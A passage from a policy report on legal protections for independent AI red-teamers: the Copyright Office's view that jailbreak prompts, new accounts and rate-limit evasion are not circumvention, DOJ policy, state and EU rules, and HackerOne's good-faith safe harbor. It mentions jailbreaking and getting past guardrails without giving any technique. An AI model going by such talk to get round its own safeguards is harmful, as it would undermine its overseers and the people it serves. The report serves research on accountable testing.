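The Council regarded the outcome as a partial win, which seems fair. Geiger had asked the Office to say so in writing if jailbreak prompts were not circumvention, and Perlmutter came close to doing that. She said much the same about new accounts and rate limits. For someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, her statements may be more useful than the exemption the Council had drafted, since they set no conditions about authorization or good faith.

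The Register gave only an opinion. The Librarian can grant exemptions, but courts decide what Section 1201 means. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024, they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, though they can still find the Register's reasoning persuasive. Her reasoning should carry the most weight on new accounts, where she cited several court decisions. She cited only one on rate limits and none on guardrails. She also qualified her conclusions with phrases such as "on this record", which leaves room for a company to argue that its own system works differently.

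The opponents' statements may also help. The DVD licensing body's lawyer told the Office that a guardrail is not an access control, so it would be awkward for the body to tell a court otherwise. But OpenAI and Midjourney made no such statement, and they are more likely to sue someone for testing a chatbot.

Testers who have to break encryption or hack a login system still risk liability under Section 1201 if they are looking for something other than a security flaw. Ayers's disc player is one example, and a phone or car whose maker has encrypted its AI software might be another. Perlmutter's reasoning about chatbots is of little help in these cases, because the law lists decrypting a protected work as an example of circumvention.

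### The 2027 round

The next proceeding that could close that gap is under way. Petitions for exemptions that would run from October 2027 to October 2030 were due on 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office published its proposed rule on 28 October and grouped the requests into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

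The Council does not seem to have tried again. In mid-November 2026, its list of its own work included no petition for AI research. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, counted 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and named six of the ten classes they fall into: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games (two classes) and repair. None of these is about testing AI, though the other four could include someone else's petition for it. If they don't, supporters will probably have to wait for exemptions that start in 2030.

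The exemption for security research seems likely to continue. Gayed reported that the Office intends to recommend renewing it unchanged, so it would still apply only to security flaws.

Perlmutter may well make the recommendations in 2027 too. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend an order keeping her in office during a dispute over who can remove her, as Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* explained. A future petitioner could cite the interviews by Pisaniello and her colleagues as evidence of deterrence. But the researchers they interviewed worried mostly about contracts, so Perlmutter could give the same answer as in 2024.

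## What prosecutors, governments and AI companies have adopted

The Copyright Office could rule only on Section 1201. Only the Justice Department or Congress could grant relief from the CFAA, and only the companies could grant relief from their terms of service and account bans. By early December 2026, no US law or official policy clearly protected people who test AI for flaws other than security flaws, and most of the protection they had came from voluntary promises.

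### The Justice Department

In September 2024, the Justice Department seemed close to giving the Council some of what it wanted. Nicole Argentieri, who then led the Criminal Division, told a symposium in Washington that AI red-teaming could help protect people from discrimination, bias and security flaws. In the speech, published as *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, she said the Department's computer crime section was revising its 2017 advice on vulnerability disclosure programs to cover reports about AI systems. Meanwhile, the Department would ask researchers and companies whether they worried that criminal laws might apply to good-faith AI red-teaming.

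Geiger and Chopra, in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, wrote that the Department of Justice was "exploring protections for AI flaw disclosure under CFAA". That was a generous reading, because the 2017 document tells organizations how to set up a disclosure program, and revising it would mostly help companies that already wanted outsiders to test their AI. HackerOne had instead asked for a policy telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith testers. The Department's own summary of the event also described the plan more narrowly, referring to "good-faith security research into AI systems".

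The Department does not seem to have published the revised advice or extended the charging policy since then. Its website has archived Argentieri's speech with a warning that the information may be outdated. In January 2026, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said that the 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. That August, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io, which promotes safe harbors for hackers, still described the policy as protecting security research. It also quoted the Department's disclaimer that the policy creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

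A procedural rule may give testers more practical help. Federal prosecutors must consult the computer crime section before they bring any CFAA charge, according to the Department of Justice's announcement of the policy. If the section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval. The same section told the Copyright Office in April 2024 that research on harmful AI outputs should be exempt. A prosecutor who wanted to charge someone for testing a chatbot for bias would therefore first have to consult officials who had supported such testing. But the section's staff and views can change, and so can the rule. The researchers interviewed by Pisaniello and colleagues doubted that improvements based on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance would last.

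The Department has since paid more attention to AI, but mainly to its misuse. In November 2026 it created a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Stephen Weiss, a task force co-chair, urged companies to "welcome independent testing".

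The guidance covers how prosecutors should treat companies. It "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular testing method, according to Smalley (2026), *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. It could still help testers a little, because prosecutors may give a company credit for detecting problems in time to fix and report them, which gives its lawyers a reason to want outsiders' findings.

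### The White House and federal agencies

In early 2025, the White House asked for suggestions on a national AI Action Plan. HackerOne wanted the government to encourage red-teaming of high-risk systems before release and periodically afterwards, and to pay for research on better testing methods. It also asked for standard ways to report AI flaws, with safe harbors for those who report them, as Cohen explained in *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*. The Hacking Policy Council filed its own comments on 15 March.

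The plan, published that July, adopted some of the ideas about testing but no safe harbor. It called for federal evaluations of the most capable models, a hackathon for academics to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and a center for sharing information about AI security threats. It also directed the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Misinformation and discrimination are two of the main problems trustworthiness researchers test for, so the administration seemed unlikely then to agree to protect these researchers.

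NIST came closer to the Council's position in its January 2025 draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The draft recommended that developers publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and give a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. But the guidance was voluntary, and NIST had not issued a final version by late August 2026.

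The same draft acknowledged that companies can struggle to tell legitimate security research from misuse when deciding whether to block a request or act against an account. It suggested giving "verified organizations and developers" early access to a model's ability to find vulnerabilities. The disclose.io project objected that this would exclude independent researchers, much as the vetting in the 2024 safe harbor proposal might have.

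Official support for security testers is more concrete. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, with counterparts in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, published a guide to running a disclosure program and working with security researchers. The guide included safe harbor language, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter.

The Council's latest appeal to the White House has the same emphasis. A White House AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses with military potential, and the control and accountability of models, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

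In "Securing Super Intelligence Requires Protecting Good-Faith Security Research", the Council asked the task force to "protect legitimate security research" in its recommendations and to consult the Council and other researchers directly, according to the Council's summary. Neither the title nor the summary mentions bias, discrimination or trustworthiness research. The Council still lists AI red-teaming among the activities it wants the law to treat more favorably, so it has not formally dropped the broader cause. But the appeal put security first, a change from 2023, when the Council's main complaint was that protections covered only security research. The Council may have judged that this administration was more likely to listen to an argument about security.

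### Congress, the states and the European Union

The most relevant bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains no provision for security research or other AI testing. Introduced on 23 July 2026, it would stop states from adopting or enforcing new duties for AI developers in the areas it covers. No hearing had been scheduled by late August.

State legislators have written more rules, but these apply to developers. The review by disclose.io covered ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills generally require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. None gives outside testers a safe harbor. Several use the phrase "good faith", but only for developers' statements or for employees who report wrongdoing.

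The reviewers also thought such laws might make developers more suspicious of legitimate researchers, because a company with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. The reviewers presented this as an inference, since no law orders companies to block those requests.

The Council's proposal on information sharing has also made little progress, because Congress has been struggling to keep even the existing protection. *Policy Pulse* noted that this protection was due to expire on 11 December 2026, after a short extension.

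The European Union has gone further, though only for some testers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to those models. They agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

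The ban on technical retaliation is close to the account protection that researchers requested in 2024. But it applies to evaluators a company has accepted under its own published criteria, and the chapter deals with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Someone who tests a hiring chatbot for racial bias through an ordinary account would get little protection from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

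### From safe harbors to flaw reports

By 2025, members of the Council and organizers of the open letter were working together. That March, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, including Geiger, Cohen and Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They still wanted safe harbors but were now also concerned with what happens after a tester finds a problem.

They first proposed a standard report for AI flaws and rules of conduct for testers. A report would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the problem and describe its likely effects, so that a company could quickly decide how serious the problem was. They also proposed that developers run disclosure programs with legal safe harbors and accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including those outside security.

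The third was a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The same jailbreak prompt often works on models from several companies, and one model may run inside thousands of other firms' products, so a tester who reports a flaw only to the maker of one product may leave the rest exposed. The system would also help HackerOne's testers when they find a fault in a model their customer doesn't own. When HackerOne endorsed the proposals, it called the lack of clear legal protection a significant barrier to outside evaluation.

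### HackerOne's safe harbor of January 2026

HackerOne turned part of this program into standard terms that companies can adopt. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a companion to the one it had introduced for conventional security research in 2022. An adopter makes four commitments:

| Commitment | Legal risk it reduces | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
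| To recognize good-faith AI research as authorized | CFAA claims by the adopter | The adopter and the tester may disagree about what counts as good faith |
| To refrain from legal action | A lawsuit by the adopter | Prosecutors and other companies have promised nothing |
| To provide limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service | A claim for breach of contract | Any term outside the exemption still applies |
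| To support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized research | Having to prove alone that the work had permission | The third party can still sue |

These commitments are almost the same as those Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024. But HackerOne's announcement included nothing like their technical safe harbor, and it did not bar companies from deciding for themselves who acted in good faith.

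The terms are meant to cover more than ordinary security flaws. CyberScoop described them as covering AI safety and the study of unintended behavior "that can impact security outcomes". That phrase leaves some doubt about whether the terms cover a simple test for racial bias, although HackerOne's 2024 letter to the Justice Department had explicitly included bias and toxic content.

The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. This is reasonable, since a company can't give permission to test someone else's system, but the terms therefore don't fully solve HackerOne's own problem. If a bank adopts them for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, a tester may find that the model itself treats customers differently by race, but the model's developer has not promised the tester any legal protection.

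Protection for the banned researcher in Geiger's example would depend heavily on the wording of the exemption from terms of service. If it covered the rule against second accounts, an operator that had adopted the exemption could not fairly sue the researcher for opening one. But the announced commitments would not prevent the operator from closing that account too.

HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the safe harbor terms, though adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles. The announcement ended with a list of customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and the US Defense Department, but customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbor.

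### What the large developers allow

The largest AI developers still prefer to choose their testers. OpenAI selects outside red-teamers through an application process, commissions the work and decides who gets which project. According to CyberScoop, some members of this network may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate program on AI safety and misuse. Both programs are useful, but neither helps researchers who want to choose their own question and test the product without asking permission.

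Anthropic's public disclosure policy allows outsiders to test only for reportable vulnerabilities. Testers may do only the minimum needed to show that a vulnerability exists, and must not disclose it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. These rules make sense for server vulnerabilities but are poorly suited to research on bias, where a single bad answer proves little and a tester may need thousands of prompts to find a pattern.

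Google made a similar distinction when it launched a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It offered rewards for problems such as attacks that steal a user's data or make an AI assistant take harmful actions. It excluded jailbreaks and objectionable content, and asked people to report those through the feedback tools in its products. Google thought a bug bounty was the wrong way to handle these flaws, though it did not dismiss them as unimportant.

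AI companies often let some people jailbreak their models but not others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's guardrails on a range of dangerous questions. Both programs were open only to people the company had accepted. Anyone else who tried the same thing could be breaking the terms of service and risk losing their account.

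AI companies now accept that outsiders can find important flaws in model behavior, which is progress since 2024. But no major developer appears to have adopted the technical safe harbor for uninvited testers. Joining an official program is probably the best way for testers to protect their accounts, because the company at least knows who is sending the suspicious prompts.

### Whether voluntary promises are enough

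A company can withdraw a voluntary promise or word it so narrowly that it covers little. If it withdrew a clear promise, it would probably struggle to sue over tests done while the promise was in force. But a researcher in the middle of a two-year study would have to stop or risk being sued.

A common argument is that companies can act without waiting for Congress, and HackerOne's standard terms save each company from writing its own. Pisaniello and colleagues suggested that companies consider pledging not to threaten good-faith researchers. Such a pledge would be useful because even a weak legal threat can be costly and disruptive, as their interviews help show.

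Cohen also sees voluntary terms as a step toward official protection. She told CyberScoop that the industry had to do the same groundwork for AI testing that helped convince the Justice Department to protect good-faith hackers in 2022. The strategy is plausible but slow, since the 2022 policy followed years of advocacy and still isn't law.

Voluntary promises are least likely to help where researchers most need them. A company like Midjourney, which had suspended researchers most often, has little reason to adopt HackerOne's terms, and nobody can force it to.
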